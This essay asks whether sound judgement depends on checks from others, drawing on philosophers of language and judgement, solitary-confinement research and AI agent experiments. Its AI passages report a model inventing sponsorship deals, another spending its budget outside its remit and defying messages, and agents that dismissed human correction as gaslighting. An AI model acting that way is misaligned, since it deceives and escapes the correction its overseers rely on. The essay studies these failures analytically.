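# Whether agents need to be checked by others to keep sound judgement

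## What does it mean to say that sanity depends on others?

People have long claimed that sanity depends on others, meaning that a mind goes wrong when nobody corrects it and that most people stay reasonable partly because others contradict them. Some philosophers have defended a version that concerns what judgement is, and some psychologists use another to explain why delusions persist. The question now matters to engineers too, because companies leave AI systems to work for days or weeks with little human input and have to decide who, if anyone, should check the results.

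In June 1968 Robin Knox Johnston, a British merchant navy officer, left Falmouth in a 32-foot ketch. He returned 313 days later, the first person to sail round the world alone without stopping. In *Sir Robin Knox Johnston*, he recalls that his radio broke down early on and that for long periods nobody knew where he was. Holm, in *The Circumnavigators*, records that Knox Johnston made contact near Melbourne after nearly five months and with a tanker the following April, and that he could hear American radio stations on the way home. Still, for most of ten months there was nobody to object to anything he thought or did. A psychiatrist examined him before and after the voyage and, by his own account, found him "distressingly normal" both times.

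The start-up Andon Labs puts AI systems in charge of small businesses, such as a vending machine in Anthropic's office that an AI was to run with no human input (Lichtenberg, 2026). In another experiment, it gave four AI models a radio station each for six months, with the same instructions, $20, and full control over music, talk and money. According to The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began as the best host, with a warm and natural style, but after 96 hours it was pairing historical disasters with jaunty songs, including a cyclone that killed 500,000 people with Pitbull's "Timber". Later, its use of the catchphrase "Stay in the manifest" rose from 80 to 229 times a day, and the phrase appeared in 99 per cent of its broadcasts for 84 days in a row. Listeners could contact the host, but it had no colleague or editor.

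One could as easily pick the opposite pair, a sailor who went wrong and a radio station that didn't. Donald Crowhurst sailed in the same race, secretly gave it up, and spent months in the Atlantic, sometimes silent and sometimes radioing false positions that led people ashore to cheer him as a likely winner. He faced ruin if the fraud came out. In his last weeks he wrote a long revelation in his logbooks about cosmic beings and the game they oversee, and he vanished from his boat in July 1969. The radio station that OpenAI's GPT hosted gave no trouble for the whole six months. Both sailors were alone and both stations lacked a supervisor, so lack of company cannot by itself explain why one sailor and one station went wrong.

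Part of the difference between Knox Johnston and Crowhurst may lie in what each could test his beliefs against. Knox Johnston writes that he constantly compared his barometer with the clouds, and he could have lost his mast within the day if he was wrong about the weather. Crowhurst could have checked beliefs about the weather the same way, but what he came to believe in those last weeks concerned cosmic beings, which no barometer could test. Gemini's station had no such check either. No instrument measures whether a catchphrase has gone stale, and the one hard signal available, money, was if anything encouraging, since it was the only station of the four to sell a sponsorship, for $45.

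### Three strengths of the claim

Someone who says that sanity depends on others may mean any of three things.

On the constitutive reading, there is no such thing as judging correctly without others. A correct judgement has to meet a standard that doesn't depend on the judge's own opinion, and holders of this view think only other people can supply one. On the causal reading, judgement decays over time without other people, much as fitness does without exercise. On the practical reading, other people improve judgement, but a test, an instrument or a careful record might do the same job.

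Either of the first two claims could be true without the other. A castaway who grew up among people might keep the standards he learned from them for life. He would then owe his judgement to others, but it wouldn't suffer from their absence. Or solitude might reliably ruin human judgement, through loneliness or lost sleep, even if a creature that had always been alone could still be right or wrong about things. The practical claim is the weakest, and it is the most useful to a designer of AI systems because it leaves open how to keep judgement sound.

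### Sanity, checks and outside evidence

An agent is anything that forms beliefs and acts on them to reach goals, whether a person or an AI system. Sanity here means keeping one's beliefs responsive to evidence, so that one eventually drops the false ones. A sane agent can therefore be wrong quite often. Sanity in this sense is not a medical diagnosis, least of all of an AI, but it is related to the clinical concept of delusion. In *A review and integration of models on delusion maintenance*, Lincoln, Romberg and colleagues (2026) start from the standard psychiatric definition of delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". They point out that forming a false belief is common, and that a delusion is striking because the person sticks with it.

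Good judgement demands more than sanity. It means reaching conclusions and decisions that are accurate, proportionate and within one's remit, and the radio stations show a failure of each kind. Grok, a model from the company xAI, invented sponsorship deals. Gemini's use of its catchphrase was disproportionate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, spent the rest of its budget on protest songs after a shooting by immigration officers and later tried to quit, which went well beyond a disc jockey's remit. Of these failures, only Grok's inventions might raise doubts about sanity, and only if they persisted despite contrary evidence.

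Social feedback is any reaction from others that tells an agent how its beliefs or conduct appear to them. *Reality Testing*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, contrasts this with "empirical feedback". In its example, a bad driver may crash (empirical) or merely hear annoyed drivers honk (social). The essay argues that only empirical feedback measures accuracy, while social feedback measures how much other people like a belief. That seems too strong, because a colleague who remarks that a dial reads 40 and not 400 is giving social feedback that also conveys a fact. The essay partly concedes this when it calls social feedback a very useful proxy and notes that most people receive a mixture of the two.

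A check is an examination of an agent's belief, plan or work by another party that can object to it. Applause is social feedback but not a check, and the same is true of the automated messages of encouragement that Andon Labs sent to Claude's station when the model tried to stop broadcasting. The company reports that the model treated the messages as coming from an authority and grew defiant. A check did work at the café in Stockholm that Andon Labs put under an AI manager named Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, Mona proposed using the high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode.

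An independent check comes from a party whose errors, information and incentives differ from those of the agent being checked. Independence comes in degrees, and the baristas were fairly independent of Mona because they knew the kitchen at first hand and had no part in placing the order. A second AI with the same inventory list might have approved the eggs for the same reason Mona ordered them. When two judges tend to make mistakes on the same cases, their errors are correlated, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

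Finally, outside evidence is correction from the world rather than from another mind, such as a failed test, an account balance, or egg on the walls of an oven.

These distinctions matter because company, correction by others and correction by the facts so often arrive together that it is easy to take them for one thing. Picture an engineer who spends a winter alone at a remote station writing control software. She speaks to nobody. Every night her test suite runs, and every morning she finds that eleven tests have failed. She has no company and nobody corrects her, yet a false belief about her code will not last long. (A false belief about whether anyone needs the code may last all winter, as no test covers it.)

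A ruler surrounded by flatterers gets far more social feedback than the engineer, but nobody checks him. His courtiers practise sycophancy, telling him what he wants to hear at the expense of accuracy. A failed harvest or a military defeat could still be evidence that he is wrong, but he learns of both from the courtiers, so he also loses much of his outside evidence.

A prisoner with no visitors loses company, correction and most outside evidence at once. If he comes to believe that his brother betrayed him, nobody will argue with him and nothing in his cell will help him check. People usually have cases like his in mind when they say that isolation drives people mad, but such cases are poor evidence of which loss does the damage. Correction can also come without company, as when an anonymous referee checks a mathematician's proof.

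### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and continues it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it, and these usually stay the same during the agent's work. Anything the agent finds out as it works has to reach the model as text.

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In rough outline, software around the model gives it a prompt with instructions, a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a program runner or an email account. The model writes a request to use one of the tools, and the software carries it out and adds the result to the text. The model then reads the whole text and writes its next request. This can go on for hours without a human reading any of it. A tool result is often outside evidence in the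 strict sense, such as whether a program ran or crashed, but it can also be another party's opinion, such as one received by email.

At any one step, the model can use only the text in its context window, which developers measure in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. The window has a limited size, and quality declines before it is full. In the design that nearly all these models share, every token can affect every other, so *n* tokens make *n*² pairs. Going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 raises the number of pairs from 100 million to 400 million. Anthropic describes the resulting decline as gradual rather than sudden, with the model recalling the window's contents less accurately as the window fills.

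Developers can work around the limit in several ways. In compaction, the model summarises a nearly full window, and the agent starts a fresh one from the summary. An agent can keep memory notes in files outside the window, writing them as it works and reading them back later. A lead agent can also hand parts of the work to sub-agents with their own clean windows. Each sub-agent may use tens of thousands of tokens and returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000.

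All of these methods lose information. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the AI Village, a long-running project in which AI agents (27 when she wrote) pursue shared goals with a group chat, email and a computer each. After 40 actions, a Village agent decides what to add to its memory file, and when the file grows too long, the agent condenses it. A note such as "I verified before reporting" can survive several condensations even though every record of the verification is gone. Kozobarich observes that within a session, agents often notice mismatches and go back to their action logs. Later, only the conclusion is left, and the agent starts its next session by taking it as given. This is one cause of drift, an agent's gradual movement away from the facts, the goal or the rules over many steps. Rereading its own notes is also not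 a check on the agent, because it wrote them with the same blind spots.

A developer can also start any number of copies of a model at once, something with no human counterpart. The copies have identical weights and differ mainly in what their context windows contain, so a hundred of them may hold different information and still be prone to the same mistakes. It is unclear whether the copies are company for one another, checks on one another, or a single agent repeated many times.

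### What would count as evidence

Experiments can do little to settle the constitutive claim. Knox-Johnston is not a counterexample, because he learned navigation from other seamen and used their standards at sea. A well-behaved AI agent is not one either, because its model learned from text that people wrote. Refuting the claim would take an agent that could tell being right from seeming right without ever having had contact with others, directly or through their writings, and nobody has one to examine. The arguments on both sides are therefore philosophical, and concern whether the facts alone can supply a standard.

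The causal claim can be tested, but how hard it is to refute depends on how its holders state it. If they mean that judgement always decays without others, one lone agent that stays sound would refute it. Knox Johnston and the GPT station both look like such agents, though the sailor had a few contacts and the station had listeners. If they mean that decay becomes more likely, single cases can't settle the question. Testing that version requires a comparison that keeps the agents, the task and the outside evidence the same and varies only whether someone who can object is present.

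Lincoln and colleagues apply a similar standard to theories of why delusions last. If a theory attributes persistence to a deficit, they require evidence that the deficit accompanies delusions, that it predicts them over time, and that reducing it makes a marked difference to whether they persist. Of the 74 accounts they found, six are social and attribute persistence partly to a continued lack of corrective feedback. They found no model of any kind whose causal claims have full empirical support. They also note a problem for explanations based on withdrawal, which is that some patients keep their delusions while still meeting people and presumably encountering contrary evidence.

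This comparison should be much easier to run with AI agents, because a developer can start the same model from the same point fifty times with a checker and fifty times without one. The radio experiment did not include such a comparison. Its results also give a reason not to attribute too much to isolation, because Claude's station apparently became steadier after April, when a newer model, Opus 4.7, took over.

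Connected groups can also go wrong. In one Village episode, the agents hallucinated a document and spent a day looking for it. When humans told them that it did not exist, they interpreted the correction as gaslighting. One of the agents later wrote a history that presents the episode as the moment they chose to trust their collective experience. The Village is not a controlled experiment, as Kozobarich says, but the episode shows that being in a group does not guarantee sanity, and that even a correct objection from outside can fail if the group has a way to explain it away. Correction could still be necessary for sanity, even though it was not enough here.

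The practical claim can be tested by comparing ways of catching errors. If a test suite or a set of instruments catches as many errors as a human reviewer at the same cost, that supports the claim's second half, that others are replaceable. If adding reviewers doesn't lower the error rate, that counts against the first half, that others help. The answer may well differ between kinds of error. Using the oven would eventually have settled the question about the eggs, even without the baristas. It is harder to think of an instrument that would have shown Gemini's station, on the eightieth day, that people were tired of "Stay in the manifest".

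## Can a lone thinker tell being right from seeming right?

A navigator who makes an arithmetic mistake feels the same as one who gets the sum right. Even alone at sea, he may discover and correct the mistake by redoing the sum, or after seeing the coast on the wrong side of the boat. Several philosophers have nevertheless argued that he could not do this reliably, or could not even count as mistaken, unless other people played some role. Their arguments differ in what they would prove and in how much they require of other people. The requirement may be someone present to object, an upbringing among others, or only the possibility that somebody could check his work.

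### Other minds as a touchstone

Immanuel Kant gave the claim its best-known form in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798). In a passage quoted by Costantini (2021) in *Madness in the Organic Order of Space*, he calls the loss of common sense (*sensus communis*) "the only universal characteristic of madness" and says that a private sense replaces it. His example is a man who, in broad daylight, sees a light burning on his table that a person standing nearby does not see.

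Kant argues, roughly, that habit and inclination affect how things look to a person, and that on his own he easily mistakes their effect for a feature of the object. The argument also needs a premise Kant leaves unstated, that other people have different habits and inclinations. If the person compares his judgement with theirs, a disagreement can reveal that part of it came from him rather than from the object. Kant concludes that other people's understanding is a touchstone for his own, and that someone who refuses to use it is liable to live in a world of his own, as in a dream.

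Kant did not mean popular opinion by common sense. Merritt, in *Humour, Common Sense, and the Future of Metaphysics in the Prolegomena*, notes that Kant distinguished *sensus communis* from common understanding, and common understanding from healthy understanding, which has to meet a standard of correctness. He also attacked the Scottish philosophers who appealed to common sense to settle questions in metaphysics. He did not want people to defer to their neighbours either. Fleischacker, in *La Ilustración de Kant*, reads his call to think for ourselves as an attack on blind religious faith. On this reading, we can still rely on what others tell us as long as we test our private thoughts. According to *Critique of the Public Sphere*, a medium of public reasoning must be reciprocal, so that others can object.

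In the *Anthropology* Kant seems to defend only the practical claim that other people improve judgement. He raises the touchstone to condemn the banning of books, complaining that a ban takes away the greatest and most useful means of correcting our thoughts, if not the only one. Ishihara (石原) quotes the passage at length in *共通感覚の欠如としての狂気* ("Madness as the Lack of Common Sense"). Kant also had experience in mind as a test. Costantini quotes his description of derangement as a train of thought with its own subjective rule, contrary to a rule that agrees with the laws of experience. The calmest patients in Kant's asylum believe that they have squared the circle or invented perpetual motion, and they disregard experience as much as they disregard other people. An inventor who watches his perpetual motion machine stop can learn that he was wrong without anyone's help.

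Kant made a stronger claim in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). As Papp explains in *Matters of Taste*, Kant argued that people must be able to communicate their knowledge to everyone, since otherwise it would not correspond to its object, and that this presupposes a common sense. Papp thinks Kant needed to add this because his earlier theory allowed different people to make different objects out of their perceptions, which made objective truth a matter of luck. Kant's claim is about what it takes to judge correctly at all, but it requires only that human minds work alike, so a castaway who had been alone from birth could meet the requirement.

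Comparing judgements with other people, the proposed touchstone, can reveal a disagreement but not who is wrong. If one man sees a candle on a table and another doesn't, feeling for heat above the table will settle the matter better than asking a third person. Kant saw that some disagreements are only about words. The political writer James Harrington reportedly believed that vapours leapt from his skin in the shape of flies, and Kant suggests that he may only have been describing how something like static electricity felt.

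Kant was less patient with Emanuel Swedenborg, a Swedish visionary who reported conversations with spirits. In 1766 he wrote that he would not blame readers who dismissed such people as candidates for the hospital without further inquiry. Ishihara objects that this shuts anyone outside the "common world" out of rational dialogue. The patient then has to test himself against his neighbours, but they need not test themselves against him, so the test is a poor check on the neighbours. Kant had earlier taken nearly the opposite view of company. In a 1764 essay, which Ishihara describes as influenced by Rousseau, he held that people in a state of nature have little occasion to go mad, and that civil society sustains and spreads madness even if it doesn't cause it.

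### Standing open to objection

Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), asks what entitles anyone to be confident. He starts from the observation that people judge badly on any matter that isn't self-evident, and that even the eminent men of past ages believed much that we now know to be false. Yet most opinions and conduct are reasonable. Mill's explanation is that people can correct their mistakes, through discussion and experience. Experience isn't enough, because "very few facts are able to tell their own story", and somebody has to argue about what they mean. Since the value of human judgement depends on its being corrigible, he concludes, we may rely on it only while the means of correction are constantly at hand. He applies this even to Newton's physics, which would deserve less confidence if nobody were allowed to question it. (Physicists did go on to question it, and replaced it.)

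Mill's conclusion is about confidence rather than truth. On his view, a hermit may be right about everything and still not be entitled to feel sure. This is mainly a practical claim, though Mill moves towards a causal one when he adds that no wise man ever acquired his wisdom in any other way. A past education isn't enough for Mill, because the thinker must still be able to hear from possible objectors, though a letter or a hostile book would suffice.

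Someone who trusts instruments will reply that people can correct their mistakes well enough by checking their ideas against the world. An engineer who finds eleven failed tests in the morning doesn't need another person to tell her that something is wrong. Mill could answer that a failed test does not reveal whether the fault is in the code or in the test, but she can think of both explanations herself and run a further test to decide between them. Mill's case is stronger when she dislikes an explanation, because she may then fail to think of it. The psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber have argued that people find faults in others' arguments more readily than in their own. She might imagine a critic, like the "impartial spectator" Adam Smith imagined judging conduct, but that critic would know only what she knows. How much this matters is an empirical question about human beings that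 the concept of judgement cannot settle.

Mill himself raises the objection that whole communities go wrong together. People who distrust their own judgement tend to trust "the world", by which they mean their own party, sect, church or class. A man who is a Churchman because he was born in London would have been a Buddhist or a Confucian if he had been born in Peking. Mill thinks the Athenian court that condemned Socrates honestly found him guilty. On his argument, an opinion therefore earns confidence by surviving contradiction, and the agreement of a hundred neighbours adds little.

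### What inquirers would settle on

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further than Mill and made the community part of the meaning of truth. In "The Fixation of Belief" (1877) he considers a man who clings to his opinions and avoids whatever might disturb them. Peirce thinks this method fails because the man will meet others who think differently, and in a saner moment it will occur to him that their opinions are as good as his own. He concludes that unless we become hermits, we need a method that settles belief for a community, and that the only stable one lets something outside anybody's thinking decide. In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878) he therefore defines a true opinion as the one on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end.

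Suppose that calling a belief true means expecting it to survive any amount of further inquiry. No one lives long enough to carry out that much inquiry alone, so the standard has to refer to a community of inquirers without definite limits.

Peirce made a similar point about chance in "The Doctrine of Chances" (1878). A man must draw one card from one of two packs, and a red card brings eternal happiness while a black one brings eternal misery. One pack has 25 red cards and one black, the other 25 black and one red. Obviously he should choose the first, which gives him a 25/26 chance of red, or about 96 per cent. But if that figure describes how often red comes up in a long run of draws, it is hard to see why it should matter to someone who will draw only once. Peirce concluded that reasoning about chances makes sense only for a person who identifies his interests with those of an unlimited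 community. Anyone who takes a probability to measure how strongly the evidence supports a single outcome, as Bayesian statisticians do, can justify the man's choice without appealing to a community.

If Peirce is right about truth, he has established a constitutive claim, but it gives a thinker's contemporaries no special authority. He conceded that human perversity might lead people to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts. A hermit could therefore be right while everyone else alive was wrong. To be right, the hermit needs only a belief that endless inquiry would confirm, not company or an upbringing.

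Facts that left no trace pose a harder problem. No inquiry will recover how many times Crowhurst sneezed on his last day aboard, though there was surely a number. A follower of Peirce can say that investigators would have agreed on the number if they had been there to count. But they would have agreed because of how many times he sneezed, so the community seems more like a way of measuring truth than its source.

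### The diary

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the most famous argument on this question. The argument is against the possibility of a private language, whose words refer to sensations that only the speaker can know, so that nobody else could understand them. A language that only one person happens to use is not private in this sense, because others could learn it. Samuel Pepys, for example, kept his diary in shorthand, but others were later able to read it.

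Wittgenstein imagines a man who wants to record each return of a certain sensation by writing "S" in a diary. The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. The man cannot define "S" in ordinary words, because others would then understand it. Instead he concentrates on the sensation as he writes the sign, in order to fix the connection between them.
2. Fixing the connection has to mean that in future he will remember it correctly.
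3. Remembering it correctly must differ from seeming to remember it correctly.
4. When he writes "S" again a week later, he has nothing to go on except his impression that this is the same sensation, and nothing could show the impression to be wrong.
5. For him, then, "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", which means that the word "right" has no use here.
6. A sign that nobody could use correctly or incorrectly has no meaning, so the diary records nothing.

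Checking one memory against another would not show the man that he is right. Wittgenstein compares this to a traveller who tries to recall when a train leaves by picturing the page of the timetable. The picture helps only because there is a real timetable that it may or may not match. Without one, the traveller is like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what he read is true. The written record doesn't help either, because it preserves the mark and not the sensation, so the man can establish that he wrote "S" on Tuesday but not whether he should have.

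A. J. Ayer answered in 1954 that every check must end with somebody recognising something. The traveller who consults the real timetable relies on his eyes, or on his ears if he asks a friend. If unaided recognition is worthless, checking with other people doesn't help. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1964 that the argument depends on the principle that a statement has meaning only if somebody could verify it. Few philosophers accept that principle now, and without it the move from step 4 to step 5 looks doubtful, since the man might be wrong even if nobody could detect it. Some defenders reply that the man's attempt fails earlier, at step 1, because staring at a sensation never gave the sign a use that he could later get right or wrong.

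Even if the argument succeeds, it does not show that a thinker needs other people. Wittgenstein goes on to suppose that whenever the man writes "S", a gauge shows that his blood pressure has risen. The man can now tell that his pressure is rising without looking at the gauge, so the sign has a use. Wittgenstein adds that it no longer matters whether the man identifies the sensation correctly. The man could discover this connection alone. When he introduces the topic, Wittgenstein also allows for people who talk only to themselves and whose language an explorer might translate. The argument requires a standard beyond the judge's own impression, which an instrument can provide, and it does not undermine a castaway's words for fish and weather.

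### Sixty-eight plus fifty-seven

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) extends the difficulty from sensations to everything, including arithmetic. Suppose that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody now asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus, which he defines like this:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

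*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, you should have answered 5. You can't refute him with your past answers, because they fit both functions. You might say that you learned to add by counting two heaps together, but he can reinterpret "count" in the same way. You might also say that you were always disposed to answer 125. Kripke replies that people are also disposed to make mistakes, that they have no disposition to give an answer when the numbers are too long to take in, and that a disposition determines what you will say, not what you ought to say. He finds no fact about your behaviour or mind that makes it true that you meant plus.

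The solution Kripke draws from Wittgenstein gives up the search for a fact that makes it true that someone is adding, and asks instead when people are entitled to say that he is. A teacher says that a child has learned to add when his answers agree with hers often enough. A person considered in isolation has no such check. He gives whatever answer he is inclined to give, and nothing distinguishes following the rule from thinking that he follows it. In a community the two can differ, because others can reject his answer. Kripke adds that someone who deviates in enough respects and cannot be corrected is unable to take part in the community's life, which comes close to Kant's idea of private sense.

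A gauge won't help here, because reading it also requires following a rule. So if Kripke is right, he has established a version of the constitutive claim that requires more than outside evidence.

Critics usually answer with a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth. Ayer imagined an infant left on an island and raised by a wolf, who grows up to invent names for the plants and animals around him. One evening he calls out his word for a harmless bird, walks closer, sees the hooked beak, and uses a different word. This looks like correcting a mistake. He might also cut a notch in a post every morning. If he remembers 29 mornings and finds 30 notches, he has some reason to doubt his memory, since forgetting a morning does not remove a notch. Rush Rhees, replying to Ayer in 1954, denied that such a Crusoe would have a language, arguing that regular reactions to birds are not yet words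 with rules for their use.

Kripke does not conclude that a physically isolated man like Crusoe cannot follow rules. He holds that when we say Crusoe follows rules, we take him into our community and apply our criteria to him. Crusoe needs no company for this, and apparently no upbringing among others. Somebody only has to be able to compare his practice with a shared one. This view is therefore a very weak reason to place a second person beside a lone worker.

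The community's own mistakes are a more serious problem. Kripke denies that he defines the correct answer as the one most people give, a definition that would make 5 correct if everybody answered 5. But then it is unclear how the community supplies what the individual lacked. Paul Boghossian pointed out in 1989 that a person may be disposed to say "horse" when he sees a cow on a dark night, and so may everyone he knows. If his disposition cannot settle what the word means because it includes errors, theirs cannot either. Simon Blackburn had argued in 1984 that the individual can do whatever the community does. Neighbours compare their answers and treat some as mistakes, and a man can do the same with his own answers from last month. This is a poorer check, because he has the same blind spots in both months. But Blackburn only needs to show that Crusoe could make a mistake at all, however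 few of his mistakes he would find.

### Two creatures and one object

Donald Davidson asked how a creature could acquire the idea of error. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he argues that to believe anything, a creature must grasp that beliefs can be false. Suppose you think there is a coin in your pocket, then empty the pocket and find nothing. On Davidson's account, real surprise involves noticing that what you believed differs from how things are, which requires the concept of a belief. He then argues that communication would provide that concept, because two speakers who understand each other must take themselves to share a world that either of them may be wrong about.

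Davidson also developed an argument about what thoughts are about, in "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991) and elsewhere. When a dog reacts to a bell, the cause of its reaction could be the bell, the vibrations in the air, or the stimulation of its ears. Nothing in the dog's behaviour singles out one of these. If a second creature reacts to the same bell, and each also reacts to the other's reactions, the two chains of causes meet at the bell. Davidson called this triangulation. He compared the lone creature to a man bolted to the ground, who could tell the direction of an object but not its distance. A second observer would give him the baseline he needs to work out the distance.

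This is another constitutive claim, and of these arguments it most clearly requires a past among others. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and happening to assemble an exact physical copy of him. He held that the copy would have no thoughts, because it had never learned its words from anything or anyone. On the same principle, a sailor who grew up among people keeps the idea of error when he goes to sea, while Ayer's infant never acquires it.

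An infant on his own can walk round a tree, touch it, and come back to it the next day. Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that perception can pick out an object without the second creature that Davidson thought necessary. Many animals perceive an object as the same size while they approach it, even though its image on the retina grows, so they perceive the object and not the stimulation. Davidson could reply that adjusting to the world is different from understanding that one was wrong. A rat can learn to avoid a trap without having any opinion about its earlier opinions. Much then depends on whether communication is the only way to gain that understanding. Davidson admitted in "Rational Animals" that he did not know how to show that it is, though he could think of no other way.

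A person who meets Davidson's condition can still make serious mistakes. Crowhurst fully met it, since he could hardly have faked his positions without firmly grasping the difference between true and false.

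## What happens to people who are cut off from others?

It is hard to tell from prisoners in solitary confinement whether judgement decays without other people, even though they seem the obvious people to observe. They lose many other things along with company, and many had psychiatric problems before they were isolated.

### Solitary confinement

In August 1979 guards at Walpole, a maximum-security prison in Massachusetts, shut the solid steel outer doors on the cells of its isolation block, so the men inside could no longer talk to their neighbours. The guards also removed radios, televisions and all reading matter except a Bible. Fifteen prisoners sued, and two psychiatrists interviewed 14 of them for about half an hour each. Grassian (1983) reports in *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement* that eleven men had become painfully sensitive to things such as noises and smells,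 ten had severe anxiety, eight had trouble thinking or remembering, and six had persecutory fears. The men's median time in isolation was two months.

Five of the men heard voices, often whispers, and usually had no way to find out whether anyone had spoken. One thought he heard guards say they would cut off his injured leg. Another compared notes with the man in the next cell, who sometimes heard things he did not: "I know one of us is crazy, but which one?" This comparison, Kant's touchstone, revealed a disagreement but gave him no way to settle it. The psychiatrists couldn't tell from an interview whether the guards had threatened to cut off the first man's leg, said something else, or said nothing.

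The men Grassian interviewed were litigants, and he had no comparison group. He argues that they tended to play down their symptoms, partly for fear that the guards would exploit a weakness. But he pressed them about gaps in their accounts, which may have produced symptoms as well as uncovered them. His best evidence is that all the men reported feeling better, usually within hours, whenever they got a break from the closed doors, which the law required for one day in every 15. Each man can therefore be compared with himself, but the comparison doesn't show which loss did the harm, because a break could restore conversation, daylight and fresh air together.

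In *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and Supermax Confinement*, the psychologist Craig Haney (2003) describes the rise in the 1990s of "supermax" prisons, built to keep men apart, and gives results from interviews with 100 randomly chosen prisoners in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, California. Some 84 per cent reported confused thinking and 41 per cent hallucinations. Because the prisoners were chosen at random, these results avoid the objection that evidence from prisoners who sue covers only the sickest or angriest. But nobody had examined these men before they went into isolation, so we can't tell from the figures how many already had these symptoms.

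For a later lawsuit, Haney (2015) re-interviewed some of the original prisoners and drew new samples, one of them random. According to ABA Journal's *Long-term solitary confinement produces 'social death,' psychologist finds*, the men he met had spent 10 to 28 years in solitary, in windowless cells where guards spoke to them by intercom. Some questioned their own existence. Most were there because of gang affiliations, which makes it less likely that they were already ill when they arrived.

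The most careful study to follow prisoners over time was done in Colorado, and its results surprised the researchers. In *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*, O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010) approached 302 men and tested most of them about every three months for a year. Some went into segregation, alone in a cell for about 23 hours a day. Others stayed in ordinary prisons, mostly after a hearing that could have sent them to segregation. The researchers split each of these groups into men with and without mental illness, and added a fifth group from a psychiatric prison. The tests covered eight areas, including anxiety, psychosis and cognitive impairment.

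Every group improved at first and then stayed much the same, although the researchers had expected the segregated men to get worse, and the mentally ill ones to do so fastest. Over the year, 7 per cent of the men got worse and 20 per cent got better. The segregated prisoners had more symptoms than ordinary adults, but they already had them at the start, and so did most of the comparison groups. The men in the psychiatric prison were the most disturbed and deteriorated the most.

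The study caused an uproar. In *"Fatal Flaws" in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, published by Solitary Watch, Grassian accused the researchers of leaving out data that contradicted their conclusions. The ACLU of Colorado (2010) complained that they had declined to run a straightforward analysis. A long-time critic of supermax prisons, writing for Human Rights Watch (2011), was less dismayed. O'Keefe answered the critics in the National Institute of Justice's *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (2017). To those who wanted her to treat psychiatric crises as evidence of harm, she replied that her team had recorded a psychotic symptom even when a clinician only mentioned past hallucinations. She also said that about twice as many men had crises in the psychiatric prison as among the mentally ill in segregation, so the same reasoning would make the psychiatric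 prison twice as harmful. That is a fair point about raw counts, but her reply doesn't include a more informative comparison with mentally ill men in ordinary prisons.

The timing of the first tests is a bigger problem. On average the men had already spent 30 days in segregation. If isolation does its damage in the first weeks, a study that starts after a month will find men who are already damaged and get no worse. Men also moved between the groups during the year, and O'Keefe accepts both as limitations. Colorado's regime was also milder than Walpole's. It offered rehabilitation programmes and rewarded good behaviour with televisions and extra family visits, so she advises against applying the results to harsher prisons. She cites a later meta-analysis, which statistically pooled studies and found that segregation did small to moderate harm, no more than imprisonment as a whole.

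Experimenters have randomly assigned prisoners to solitary confinement, but only for days, and nobody could ethically do so for a year. In 1963 Richard Walters and colleagues reported on 40 volunteers, half of whom spent four days alone. The isolated men grew more anxious but did no worse on mental tests. In 1972 Paul Gendreau and colleagues isolated ten prisoners for a week, kept ten others in their usual routine, and found that the isolated men's brain waves slowed.

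Most of this research counts symptoms, so it only indirectly measures sanity in the sense of dropping false beliefs. A person can be anxious, sleepless and unable to bear everyday noise, and still judge their situation accurately.

### People or stimulation?

Experiments at McGill University suggested that some effects of isolation may have little to do with the absence of other people. In the early 1950s the psychologist Donald Hebb and his students paid young men $20 a day to lie on a bed and do nothing. Bexton, Heron and Scott described 22 of them in 1954. Translucent goggles let in light but no shapes, gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled touch, and a foam pillow and a humming air conditioner masked sound. Most of the men gave up within two or three days. Many hallucinated, seeing dots and patterns at first and, in some cases, whole scenes later, such as a procession of squirrels with sacks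 over their shoulders.

Part of the work looked at the students' beliefs. They could ask to hear recorded talks arguing that ghosts and telepathy are real. Their belief in such things increased more than that of a comparison group that heard the same talks in ordinary conditions, and a few later borrowed library books on the subject. People with little to occupy their minds apparently give too much weight to whatever information they get.

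The students were also mostly alone, though an experimenter could speak to them. Expectations affected what people reported too. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put people in an ordinary, well-lit room for four hours. Some had first signed a forbidding release form and seen a "panic button". They reported more strange effects than people who believed they were a control group.

Cleaner evidence comes from people who lose stimulation but still have company. Lotfi Merabet and colleagues (2004) blindfolded 13 volunteers with normal sight for five days. The volunteers continued to talk to people, yet ten of them had visual hallucinations, which they recognised as unreal. Some people with sight loss develop Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which they see patterns, faces, animals or landscapes and know that none of it is there. Jones, Ditzel-Finn and colleagues (2021), in *An overview of psychological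 and social factors in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, estimate that 11 to 15 per cent of people with sight loss develop it, and perhaps as many as one in five. The usual explanation is that the visual part of the brain becomes more active when it receives less input from the eyes.

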